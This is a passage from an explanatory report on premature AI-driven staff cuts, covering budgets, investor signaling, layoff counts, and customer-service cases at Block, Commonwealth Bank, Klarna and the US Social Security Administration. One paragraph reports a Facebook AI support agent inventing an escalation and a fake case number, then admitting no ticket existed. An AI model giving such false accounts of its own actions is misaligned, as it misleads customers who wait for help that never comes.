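In July, after staff complained about the time it took to meet the target, headquarters lowered it to 100 without first looking at the queries. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding and others treated it as guidance, so 19 branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare staff under the two targets in the same month.

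The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per person a month, or 30 percent. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of those 29. The fall in useful queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 percent, possibly because they had more time for customers, but the researchers could not identify the reason. The sales figures come from only eight branches.

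The study measured whether queries were relevant to work, not whether the assistant's answers were correct. A salesperson's sensible question would count as a success even if the assistant gave the wrong product specification. The results still matter for staff cuts because a manager can easily mistake use for work done. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees and the same target assumes that every query saves five minutes. It would count 200,000 queries a month as 16,700 hours saved, the work of about 104 people. If 31 percent of the queries were filler, the firm would have overestimated its savings by 32 posts, even if the AI answered every other question perfectly.

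### Committing the money first

Budgets can produce the same result without anyone exaggerating. Suppose a support department has 200 staff who earn $50,000 each, and its budget for next year is capped at the current $10 million. In October the company signs an AI contract that will cost the department $1.5 million a year. To stay within the cap, the finance team cuts the payroll budget to $8.5 million, which removes 30 posts from January.

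The pilot ends in March and shows that the AI can take over the work of 12 people. By then the budget has no money for the other 18. The manager can ask for an extra $900,000, which means reopening a plan senior executives have already approved, or carry on 18 people short. A bad pilot result therefore comes too late to change the number of staff, though it can still change how the remaining staff work.

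Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years and found that the two rose together. He explains that managers who have invested heavily in AI must show a return quickly, and that cutting payroll is the fastest way. Some companies laid people off before investing, to free up money for AI. The pattern doesn't prove that AI spending caused the cuts, since a company with falling profits might both invest in AI and lay people off. Ma also found that investors' average reaction to these layoffs was close to zero.

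Microsoft and Meta have said that they needed to cut headcount to free up cash, according to *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026). Both are spending heavily on data centers. Unlike cuts made because managers expect AI to do the work, cuts made to pay for AI don't depend on what AI can do, so better tests would not prevent them. The remaining staff still have to cover the work, and an AI that is not ready may be the only help they get.

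Few firms spend enough on AI for its cost to explain large staff cuts. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and about 30 percent expected to spend more than $1 million. At the large-firm median of $258 per employee, a firm with 1,000 staff would spend $258,000, which it could recover by cutting about five posts at $50,000 each. If an ordinary firm cuts a tenth of its staff and cites the cost of AI, that cost is unlikely to be the main reason.

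Expected savings are the larger risk at such firms. Baslandze and colleagues measured the productivity gain from AI in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker, and they also calculated a gain from the executives' own figures, as

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

The implied gain averaged 0.6 percent in 2025 and was expected to average 1.8 percent in 2026. Executives directly reported larger gains in both years. The researchers think the difference reflects a delay, because staff are still learning to use the tools and the revenue will come later. That may be right, since the gains reported for 2025 were close to those implied for 2026. But a finance team that uses the reported gain to set next year's payroll is relying on revenue the company has not yet received.

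Firms that rated reducing labor costs as a very important reason to invest in AI showed no clear difference in expected 2026 productivity growth from firms that did not. Firms that gave developing products the same importance expected growth about 1.2 percentage points higher than firms that did not, and the difference was about 1.1 points for reaching customers.

Gartner (2026) found a similar result among larger companies. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that had piloted or deployed AI agents or other automation. About 80 percent reported workforce reductions, and the rates were almost the same at companies with high returns from the technology as at those with small or negative returns. Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin said that workforce reductions may free up room in the budget but do not create returns.

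This is what one would expect if companies decided on cuts without regard to how well the AI worked, but also if they cut for reasons unrelated to AI. The 80 percent figure covers reductions at companies that use automation, but does not show that automation caused them. Return on investment also does not measure reliability. Gartner sells advice on AI and might also sell advice on investing in staff skills, which it recommends.

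It is unclear how firmly companies hold to their AI budgets. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* of 130 US leaders at the end of 2025, 67 percent said they would maintain AI spending even in a recession. But nearly 70 percent of executives surveyed by the employment company G-P said they would reduce it if projects failed to deliver measurable results, according to Fair Play Talks. A company could protect its AI budget from a recession but still reduce it after poor results. In that case a failed pilot might end the contract, but would not bring back staff already cut to fund it.

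### Why competition can push every firm too far

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms can cut too many jobs even when each one calculates correctly, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the market shares the lost sales.

Their model has N identical firms. Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the sales that the whole market loses as a result, and k a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. A firm acting alone feels only its own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N, so it automates a share of its tasks equal to

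(s − ℓ/N) / k

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate only

(s − ℓ) / k

Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so the saving s is $70. Workers spend half their income on this market's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of the income they lose. Each automated task then reduces the market's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. The extra cost of automating a task rises steadily from zero for the easiest to $100 for the hardest, so k is $100. With seven firms, each loses only $5 of the $35, so it automates (70 − 5) / 100 = 65 percent of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would automate (70 − 35) / 100 = 35 percent.

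| What the seven firms do | Change in profit, averaged over all of a firm's tasks |
|---|---|
| All automate 35 percent | +$6.13 for each firm |
| All automate 65 percent | +$1.63 for each firm |
| Six automate 35 percent and one automates 65 percent | +$10.63 for the one |
| Six automate 65 percent and one automates nothing | −$19.50 for the one |

All seven firms would be better off if they all stopped at 35 percent, but each can gain by automating more, so an agreement to stop there would not hold. A firm that refuses to automate does worst, because it loses sales and saves nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several remedies, including retraining, a universal basic income and giving workers shares in the firm, and find that only a tax on automation fully eliminates the excess automation. In this example the tax would be $30 per task, equal to the part of the lost sales that each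 firm ignores.

The model doesn't account for reliability, because it assumes that AI and workers produce the same output on every task. Firms in it would cut too many jobs even with a perfect AI. The paper doesn't include the cost of errors, but it can be added in the same way as lost sales. Suppose each automated task causes an average of $20 in error costs, of which the firm pays $5 and its customers pay $15. Each firm, deciding on its own, would then automate 60 percent of its tasks. The best share would be 15 percent, counting all the lost sales and all the error costs.

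The model is a weak explanation of the cuts so far, because a national fall in employment of less than 0.4 percent would barely affect consumer spending. In the basic model, each firm's best choice is also 65 percent whatever its rivals do, so it can't explain a chief executive cutting staff because a competitor has just done so.

### When cutting early makes sense

Executives can defend an early cut if they have good reason to think the AI will soon be ready. Waiting three months for a better model would cost the insurer from the earlier examples $250,000 in wages. If it dismissed its 20 helpline staff now, it might lose $100,000 to delays and errors in those three months, and $1 million in rehiring costs and lost customers if the better model never came. The early cut would pay for itself as long as the chance of that failure was below 15 percent:

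(250,000 − 100,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.15

If customers also lost $100,000 during the three months, and the insurer counted that loss, the chance would have to be below 5 percent. An executive can therefore be right to cut staff early, but only with strong reasons for confidence, and the case for doing so weakens as more of the harm falls on other people.

Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives' forecasts of their firms' sales and employment closely matched what happened a year later. Executives' forecasts about AI have a poorer record. A survey by the consultancy McKinsey (2026) found that companies' AI-related staff reductions over the past year fell well short of what respondents had expected in 2025. The share who said AI had contributed to their organization's operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Even so, a larger share of respondents than in 2025 expected reductions in the coming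 year.

Some industries may already be seeing the gains. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising quickly in a few US industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink. This supports the executives who acted early in those industries, but it doesn't show how often the AI makes mistakes.

Firms can also prepare for better AI without dismissing anyone. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce their headcount how this would happen, and the firms expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. This keeps experienced staff longer and gives the firm more time to find out whether the AI works. But the firm still loses staff each time someone leaves and isn't replaced, so a hiring freeze that lasts for years can leave it as short of staff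 as a layoff would.

Other cuts would have happened without AI. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, analyzed annual reports for *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) and found that AI played a part in less than 10 percent of corporate restructurings. Angelo reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said some companies engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Announced job cuts in the United States fell to 617,189 in the first ten months of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). Some of the 60 percent of executives who told Davenport and Srinivasan that they had cut staff in anticipation of AI may have needed to cut for other reasons.

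A firm's stated reason for cutting support staff matters less to customers than what happens to the work. If the firm loses a third of its customers and a third of its support staff, each remaining employee has as many cases as before, and AI need not take on any of them. If the number of cases stays the same and AI takes over those of the people who left, its errors reach customers whether the firm cut staff to fund AI, meet a target or get through a bad year.

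## Staff cuts as a signal to investors

A chief executive who announces that AI has replaced staff is also speaking to shareholders. They want to know which companies can raise profits with AI, but they can see a layoff more easily than they can watch the AI at work. How much they can learn from the announcement depends on how much the same announcement would hurt a company whose AI doesn't work.

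### When a signal is informative

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signaling in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't tell in advance which applicants are productive. Suppose productive people find a degree easy, and others find it so hard that a higher salary would not justify the effort. Then only productive people take degrees, and employers can treat a degree as a sign of productivity even if it teaches nothing useful. If everyone found the degree easy, everyone who wanted the salary would take one, and employers couldn't use it to identify productive applicants.

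The same condition applies to companies. Let G be what a company gains when investors believe it. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if

cost to a good company < G < cost to a bad company

If G is larger than both costs, both kinds of company send the signal and investors learn nothing from it. Economists call this pooling.

Three hypothetical companies each consider dismissing 200 people and attributing the cuts to AI. In the first year, severance pay cancels out the wages saved. A company's value would rise by $30 million if investors believed its AI did the work of 200 people.

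| Company | Situation | Customers lost through the cut | Result of announcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its AI does the work of the 200 | None | +$30 million |
| B | It hired 200 people too many | None | +$30 million |
| C | It needs the 200, and its AI fails at their work | $50 million | −$20 million |

Because C doesn't announce a layoff, investors can infer from one that a company can manage without the 200 people. They can't infer why, because the cut costs B no more than it costs A, and adding the words "because of AI" is free. Even C may announce a layoff if its customers leave slowly and its executives' pay depends on this year's share price. The executives may then count only the first $10 million of the loss and expect to come out $20 million ahead.

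*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) applies the same theory to companies' claims about AI in general. Outsiders can hardly check an algorithm's design, the quality of a company's data or the skill of its engineers, so a weak company can easily copy a strong one's claims. The temptation is greater when managers' pay depends on the short-term share price, and when a company is short of money and needs a good story to raise more.

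A better signal than staff cuts would cost a company more when its AI fails more often. If a company promised $1,000 to every customer who received a wrong decision from its AI, the promise would cost $1 million over 100,000 decisions at a 1 percent error rate and $8 million at 8 percent. A company that knew its error rate was 8 percent would hesitate to make that promise, but it could announce a layoff as easily as a company with a reliable AI.

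### What share prices can reveal

Economists measure how investors react to news with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then subtract that normal movement from what happened around the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their usual drift. If a share with a β of 1 and no drift rises 3 percent on a day when the market rises 2 percent, its abnormal return is 1 percent. Researchers add up these returns over a few days and average them across many companies, so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

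The method works only if the announcement surprised investors and the company released no other important news at the time. It also measures investors' opinions, so a positive result would show that they expected higher profits, perhaps because of the wages saved, whatever they thought of the AI. Harm to customers lowers the share price only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it.

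### The Block case

The best-known share-price gain after an AI layoff was Block's, on 26 February 2026, when the company announced 4,000 job cuts. Republic World's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes 4,000 Jobs to Lead 'AI-First' Overhaul* put the gain at 24 percent. That figure comes from extended trading, after the stock exchange had closed, when fewer shares change hands and prices swing more, but people often repeat it as a one-day rise. Reuters' *Jack Dorsey's Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026) gave 22 percent for the same evening, and Kurtenbach (2026), in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, reported more than 20 percent before the market opened the next morning.

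Block also published its quarterly results that day. Adjusted earnings were 65 cents per share against the 64 cents analysts expected, and revenue was slightly below their forecast, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026). Results that close to expectations can't explain a share price jump of more than 20 percent. However, Block raised its profit forecast for 2026, and a smaller payroll would raise profits. If each job cost $150,000 a year, cutting 4,000 would save $600 million annually, which investors could have welcomed without believing anything about AI.

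Block arguably resembled company B. Less than three weeks earlier, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a smaller round of cuts. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. Chief executive Jack Dorsey conceded that Block over-hired during the pandemic, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*. He said the company had corrected this by mid-2024, so by his account over-hiring does not explain the 2026 cut.

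Block's results since then support Dorsey. In August he said AI was helping the company release products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Third-quarter results in November beat forecasts, and the shares rose 16 percent the next day (Moadel, 2026, *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook*).

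Those results still don't show that AI took over the work of 4,000 people. Adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some unusual charges, rose 92 percent to $923 million, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits almost all of the improvement to lending through Block's Cash App. The figures imply that adjusted operating income grew by about $440 million over the year, while gross profit grew by about $580 million. Business growth was more than enough to explain the higher profit, and operating costs not deducted from gross profit must have risen, perhaps because of loan losses. Block has shown that it can grow after deep staff cuts, but its profits are a poor guide to its error rate.

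### Reactions to other companies' layoffs

Block is an exception. Investors used to welcome layoffs that companies presented as strategic restructuring and punish those that followed falling sales. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts matched recent layoff announcements with earnings reports and share prices and found that this had changed. The increase in layoffs came mainly from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation, but shares in these companies fell by an average of 2 percent, and by more when the company cited restructuring (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*).

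According to Goldman, investors did not believe the stated reasons for the cuts. Compared with others in their industries, the companies had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and slower profit growth, so the cuts may have been a way to cover those costs. The 2 percent figure is less precise than it seems. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes it as a shortfall against the market, which is different from a fall in share price. The analysis also groups AI with other kinds of automation and restructuring.

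CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their share price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Those 13 were down about 25 percent on average, with Nike down about 35 percent and Salesforce about 32 percent.

This count is weak evidence that investors punished these companies. If each share had an even chance of rising or falling, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The count also uses raw prices, which include market-wide movements, and the companies made their announcements on different dates. Salesforce may have fallen because investors feared that AI would compete with its software. The average covers only the companies that fell. If the other ten had gained about 33 percent on average, the whole group would have broken even.

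Ma's study of hundreds of announcements comes closer to an academic event study. It found an average reaction close to zero, and for more than half of the events the reaction was negative or close to zero. Ma lists Block among the companies whose shares did jump. He does not say over how many days he measured the reaction, so the study could have missed a quick rise that soon faded.

These sources differ on whether investors are indifferent or mildly hostile to staff cuts, but none found that investors reliably reward them. An executive who expects a reward because of Block's example is generalizing from an unusual case.

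### AI washing

AI washing extends beyond layoffs to exaggerated claims about how much a company uses AI. Wen and Guo tried to measure this among Chinese listed companies outside the financial sector, with data from 2018 to mid-2025. To score what companies claimed, they counted AI terms in financial reports and multiplied the count by a rating from an AI model, Qwen-VL, of how exaggerated the company's investor slides were. To score what companies did, they combined patents on core algorithms, AI spending recorded as an asset, and the share of pay that went to key technical staff.

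Companies' claims did not predict their later actions, and the gap between the two was wider among companies short of finance. The companies that exaggerated most earned unusually high share returns for three to six months after their disclosures, then unusually low returns from six to twelve months. Social security funds and larger mutual funds, which visit companies in person, noticed the gap and sold. Wen and Guo also describe a 2025 US study in which Li found a similar short-lived premium for talk about AI.

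Both studies concern AI claims in general, so they don't show that an empty claim about layoffs earns the same premium. The Chinese results also depend on which claims one AI model classified as exaggerated. Still, the timing helps explain why an executive might make such a claim, since three to six months of higher share prices is long enough to affect a bonus or a share sale. A proper test of the AI would take about as long.

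Managers' confidence in AI is not much help to an investor judging whether it has made a company more productive. Ma and his colleagues analyzed about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls. Managers' tone about AI was consistently optimistic and had no significant relationship to their companies' productivity.

### How far to trust the counts of AI layoffs

The most widely quoted US figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find new work. It recorded 75,321 announced job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 20,992 of these, or 28 percent, to AI (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which is 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than a year earlier.

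The numbers record the reasons employers give in their announcements. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that they do not independently measure what caused each cut. The monthly pattern supports this caution. Employers blamed AI for about 16,100 cuts a month from January to July, about 2,900 a month from August to October, and 20,992 in November. The count rises and falls with announcements from a few large companies, not with changes in AI's ability to do office work.

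It also includes work that staff still do. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. That leaves years to test the technology, so the plan may not be premature. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the highest figure on record for the industry, but Blumenfeld doesn't say how many they attributed to AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

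The count could be too low as well as too high. A company that fears a backlash from staff or customers may leave AI out of its layoff announcement, and a company that stops hiring instead has no layoffs to announce.

Several economists think overstatement is the larger problem. According to CBS News, Ben May of Oxford Economics suspects that some firms blame technology because it sounds better than admitting they hired too many people, and Lisa Simon, chief economist at the data company Revelio Labs, has similar doubts. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data does not show AI replacing workers en masse. In CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear*, from November 2026, the management scholar Cappelli called some of the announcements spin that investors want to hear.

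The labor data can't show whether AI replaced workers at any one company. The 142,393 cuts are less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States, so even if AI had taken over the work in every case, the effect would be hard to find in national statistics. Checking a company's claim would require looking at who, or what, now does the work.

### Undone work and badly done work

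If a company's claim about AI is empty, nobody does the work its customers need, and if the claim is premature, an AI does that work badly. Suppose a claims department of ten people decides 1,000 claims a week and then loses three of its staff.

- If the company only said that AI would take over, the seven remaining people can decide 700 claims. The backlog grows by 300 a week and reaches 3,000 after ten weeks. Claimants wait for money and staff rush. Managers can see the queue, and claimants complain about it.
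- If an AI does take over the 300 claims and gets 8 percent of them wrong, it makes 24 wrong decisions a week, compared with six for staff who get 2 percent wrong. There is no queue, and the department looks as productive as before. Over ten weeks, 180 more people than before receive a wrong decision, and many of them may never find out.
- If the three people had too little to do, as in company B, their colleagues can absorb the work and customers may notice nothing.

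These situations need different remedies. The first calls for more staff, and testing the AI would not reveal the problem because the AI isn't doing the work. The second calls for checks on the AI's decisions, because the problem would not show up in waiting times. A regulator or insurer that takes the company's announcement at face value could look for the wrong problem.

A company that falsely says AI has replaced its staff can also end up relying on the AI before it is ready. Managers who face a backlog and have told everyone that AI is doing the work may be tempted to give it cases it was never tested on. The public statement then makes the mistake harder to correct, because an executive who rehires has to admit to investors that the AI fell short, and may put that off while the errors continue.

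False claims also mislead other companies. When Dorsey says others can copy Block's approach, a competitor may take Block's layoff as evidence that the technology is ready. If part of the layoff had other causes, the competitor could lay off people whose work its AI can't do.

### How much signaling explains

A cut can work as a signal only if investors hear about it, and many cuts are not announced. Cuts announced by the end of November and attributed to AI came to a little over a quarter of the 502,000 US jobs that the finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to eliminate in 2026. Given the forecast's margin of error, the share could be from about a fifth to a little over half. The comparison is rough because the forecast is for the net change in jobs and the announcements include plans for later years. But it suggests that a large part of the reduction is happening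 through unfilled posts and small cuts that nobody announces.

The jump in Block's shares also came too late to have caused many of the cuts. Most executives in the survey that Davenport and Srinivasan reported had already made anticipatory cuts two months earlier. They could still have cut staff in the hope of the share-price rise that restructuring used to bring. Ma thinks managers do expect layoffs to increase their company's value.

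Signaling to investors therefore explains the wording and timing of layoffs better than the decision to hand work to AI too early. It probably matters most at listed companies whose shares are lagging or that need to raise money, where a few months of a higher share price are worth a lot to executives. At private firms, public bodies and departments that quietly leave posts empty, targets and budgets are the more likely cause.

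## What happened when AI replaced customer service staff

Customers whose problems aren't solved often get in touch again, so a premature staff cut shows up sooner in customer service than in most kinds of work. How many staff a company still needs depends on how many customers come back after the AI has dealt with them and how long the remaining calls take.

### Why the work shrinks less than the number of calls

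Suppose a call center takes 10,000 calls a week and staff spend six minutes on each, or 60,000 minutes in total. The company then introduces an AI that closes 40 percent of the calls without passing them to a person. A manager might expect to need 40 percent fewer staff.

The AI closes mostly easy calls, though. If those took staff three minutes each, the 4,000 calls took only 12,000 minutes of work. The other 6,000 calls average eight minutes, or 48,000 minutes. A quarter of the customers whose calls the AI closed ring back because they still have the problem. These 1,000 repeat calls also take eight minutes each, since the customer has to explain everything again and staff may have to correct what the AI said. Staff now handle 7,000 calls in 56,000 minutes, only about 7 percent less time than before.

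The general formula is

new workload / old workload = (1 − c + c × r) × (new minutes per call / old minutes per call)

where c is the share of calls the AI closes and r is the share of those customers who come back. In the example, this is (1 − 0.4 + 0.1) × 8/6 = 0.93. The result depends heavily on r:

| Share of the AI's customers who come back | Calls that reach staff | Minutes of work | Change in workload |
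|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 48,000 | −20% |
| 10% | 6,400 | 51,200 | −15% |
| 25% | 7,000 | 56,000 | −7% |
| 37.5% | 7,500 | 60,000 | None |
| 50% | 8,000 | 64,000 | +7% |

The AI closes 40 percent of calls in every row, so a manager who knows only that number can't tell whether the staff's workload has gone up or down. If the company cuts its staff by 40 percent and a quarter of customers call back, the remaining staff have 36,000 minutes a week, enough for 4,500 of the 7,000 calls. The other 2,500 callers wait or give up, and those who try again add to the next week's calls.

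If a better AI closed 70 percent of calls, only 5 percent of those customers called back, and the remaining calls averaged ten minutes, the workload would fall by 44 percent.

### What a closed chat can hide

Call centers use the word "containment" for keeping a customer's contact within the automated system. A chat can end there because the AI solved the problem, the customer gave up, or the customer decided to phone instead. A dashboard that counts closed chats as solved problems includes all three. Tracking repeat contacts across phone, chat and email would identify the customers who tried again, but not the ones who gave up.

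In April 2026, a video creator named Daniel Fisk Bennett spent days asking Facebook's AI support agent to help him change the name on his page. He sent dozens of messages and asked for a person. The agent told him it was escalating the case to a human colleague and gave him a case number. When he challenged it, the agent admitted that the number was fake and that no ticket existed (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). A customer who believed the first reply would have stopped writing and waited for a call, even though nobody was going to call.

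California lawmakers have responded to customers' difficulty in reaching a person. From 1 January, businesses there must try to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

Callbacks also distorted a dashboard at the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. By June 2025 its field offices had 13 percent fewer staff than in October 2024, and calls were increasing. The cuts were part of a wider reduction in the federal workforce, not a decision to replace people with AI, but the agency had an AI bot on its phone line. KFF Health News found that callers complained of canned replies unrelated to their questions.

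The Social Security Administration's inspector general audited the agency's phone figures in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). According to KFGO's report on the audit, the agency calculated an average wait of 15.9 minutes by counting anyone who immediately asked for a callback as having waited zero minutes. Those callers actually waited an average of 111 minutes, while callers who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes. If everyone belonged to one of these two groups, about 27 percent stayed on the line and the true average was about 97 minutes, about six times the published figure.

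The agency's leaders welcomed the audit because it also found that phone service had improved during the year, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Commissioner Frank Bisignano had told lawmakers that the agency changed its wait-time measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. Fox News reported that about 87 percent of callers who answered a survey said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The survey left out everyone who dealt only with the automated system, so it can't show how well the bot worked.

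Extra phone staff probably account for part of the improvement. Starting in July 2025, the agency moved 1,000 field office staff to the phones, increasing its number of call center agents by 25 percent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. The center, a left-leaning research group, says many of the reassigned staff had only a few hours of training for the job.

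### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank confirmed to Reuters (2025) that it was cutting 45 jobs. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bank said it no longer needed the posts because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank also argued that automating simple queries freed staff for complex ones, and pointed to about 220 open frontline jobs elsewhere in its retail business.

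By this account, the bank based the cut on a measured result rather than an anticipated one, but it had only a few weeks of results. At six minutes each, 2,000 calls a week would take 200 hours, which is the work of about seven people if each spends 30 hours a week on calls. To keep 45 people busy, the calls would have had to last about 40 minutes each. The bank may have had other savings in mind, since a bot that sends callers to the right specialist also shortens the calls it doesn't finish. The bank did not publish how it got from 2,000 calls to 45 job cuts.

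The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, disputed the claim. Its members said calls were going up and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union complained that the bank would not be open about its call volumes and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, the union put the total number of jobs at risk at 90 and accused the bank of sending some of the work overseas.

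Both sides could have been partly right. If the bot removed 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more for other reasons, staff would have had 1,000 more calls to answer. The bank could truthfully say the bot had saved 2,000 calls, but it would have needed more staff.

On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the 45 redundancies without a ruling from the commission. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized and offered the 45 workers a choice of keeping their jobs, moving to other work in the bank, or leaving with a payout. According to the union, the bank admitted that management had failed to consider that the increase in calls would last for several months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), summarizing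 the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded that workloads had risen. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025), citing the same newspaper, adds that the bank had to admit that the 2,000-call reduction had not happened.

The case is good evidence that the bank based a bad staffing forecast on a few weeks of data. We can learn little from it about how reliable the bot was, because neither side published how often it misunderstood callers or how long customers waited. Only the staff were clearly harmed. Kathryn Sullivan, who worked at the bank for 25 years, spent her last few years there writing scripts and procedures for its messaging chatbot. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she says her team never thought the chatbot could handle the whole process, let alone replace them. She was among the 45 and chose not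 to return.

The bank could correct its mistake cheaply because it did so within weeks and because the 45 jobs were less than 2 percent of its roughly 2,400 contact center staff. It has since made much larger cuts, which the union counts at more than 1,000 jobs in the first nine months of 2026, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). Many of these were in technology, not customer service, and the bank says more than 500 of the people affected moved to other roles within it.

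### Klarna

Critics and supporters of AI in customer service both cite Klarna more readily than any other company, and each side has some of the facts. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's models, was doing the work of 700 agents. The company also said that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent and that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before. Some of this work was easy, since many customers only wanted to know whether they had paid.

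Gergely Orosz, who writes *The Pulse*, tested the assistant that year. He found it "underwhelming" because it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him to a person, but he praised it for not inventing answers. For customers, this is a fairly safe way for an AI to fail, provided there are enough staff to take the cases it passes on.

In December 2024, Klarna said it had hired no one for a year. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. Headlines treated this as a failure of the AI.

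At the time of the announcement, the new hiring consisted of two freelance agents in a pilot that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Klarna told Fortune that it was otherwise still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first". Within days Siemiatkowski disputed the headlines, saying the assistant was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. The assistant still took two thirds of customer service chats, and Klarna was giving it more work, such as telling people why Klarna had refused them certain services, which it could not do at launch. In November 2025 Klarna raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of 853 full-time agents.

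Klarna reversed its policy on customers' access to human staff, but it did not take work back from the AI. Siemiatkowski's admission about quality concerned the service as a whole, and he did not say how often the AI's answers were wrong.

Klarna's own estimates are hard to interpret. In 2024 it equated 2.3 million conversations a month with the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 conversations each. In 2025 it equated 1.3 million errands with the work of 800 agents, or about 1,600 errands each. Klarna may have counted several conversations as one errand, the AI may have moved on to harder cases, or the company may have changed its method. The estimates therefore don't show whether the AI had become more useful or customers had needed more than one conversation to solve a problem.

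The 700 agents worked for outside contractors, not for Klarna. Siemiatkowski says the contractors moved them to other clients and nobody lost a job, according to Customer Experience Dive, but he is the only source for that claim. Klarna could easily reverse the change because it could order more or fewer hours from the contractors without dismissing or rehiring anyone. A company that employs its own agents takes a bigger risk if it copies Klarna.

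Klarna's own workforce has also shrunk, from 7,000 to 3,000, and Siemiatkowski expects it to fall below 2,000 by 2030. He credits AI, although the company laid off about 10 percent of its staff in 2022, before it had the assistant. He now describes human service as a "VIP experience" and AI as the cheap service that everyone gets. He also says Klarna should offer a human agent to everyone who wants one. If the company reserves human agents for its best customers, those who most need help with a disputed debt could be left with the AI.

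### When the AI gives bad advice or takes the wrong action

At Commonwealth Bank and Klarna, the documented problems were workload and service quality. In other cases the AI's output was itself dangerous, and the most serious case involved a charity.

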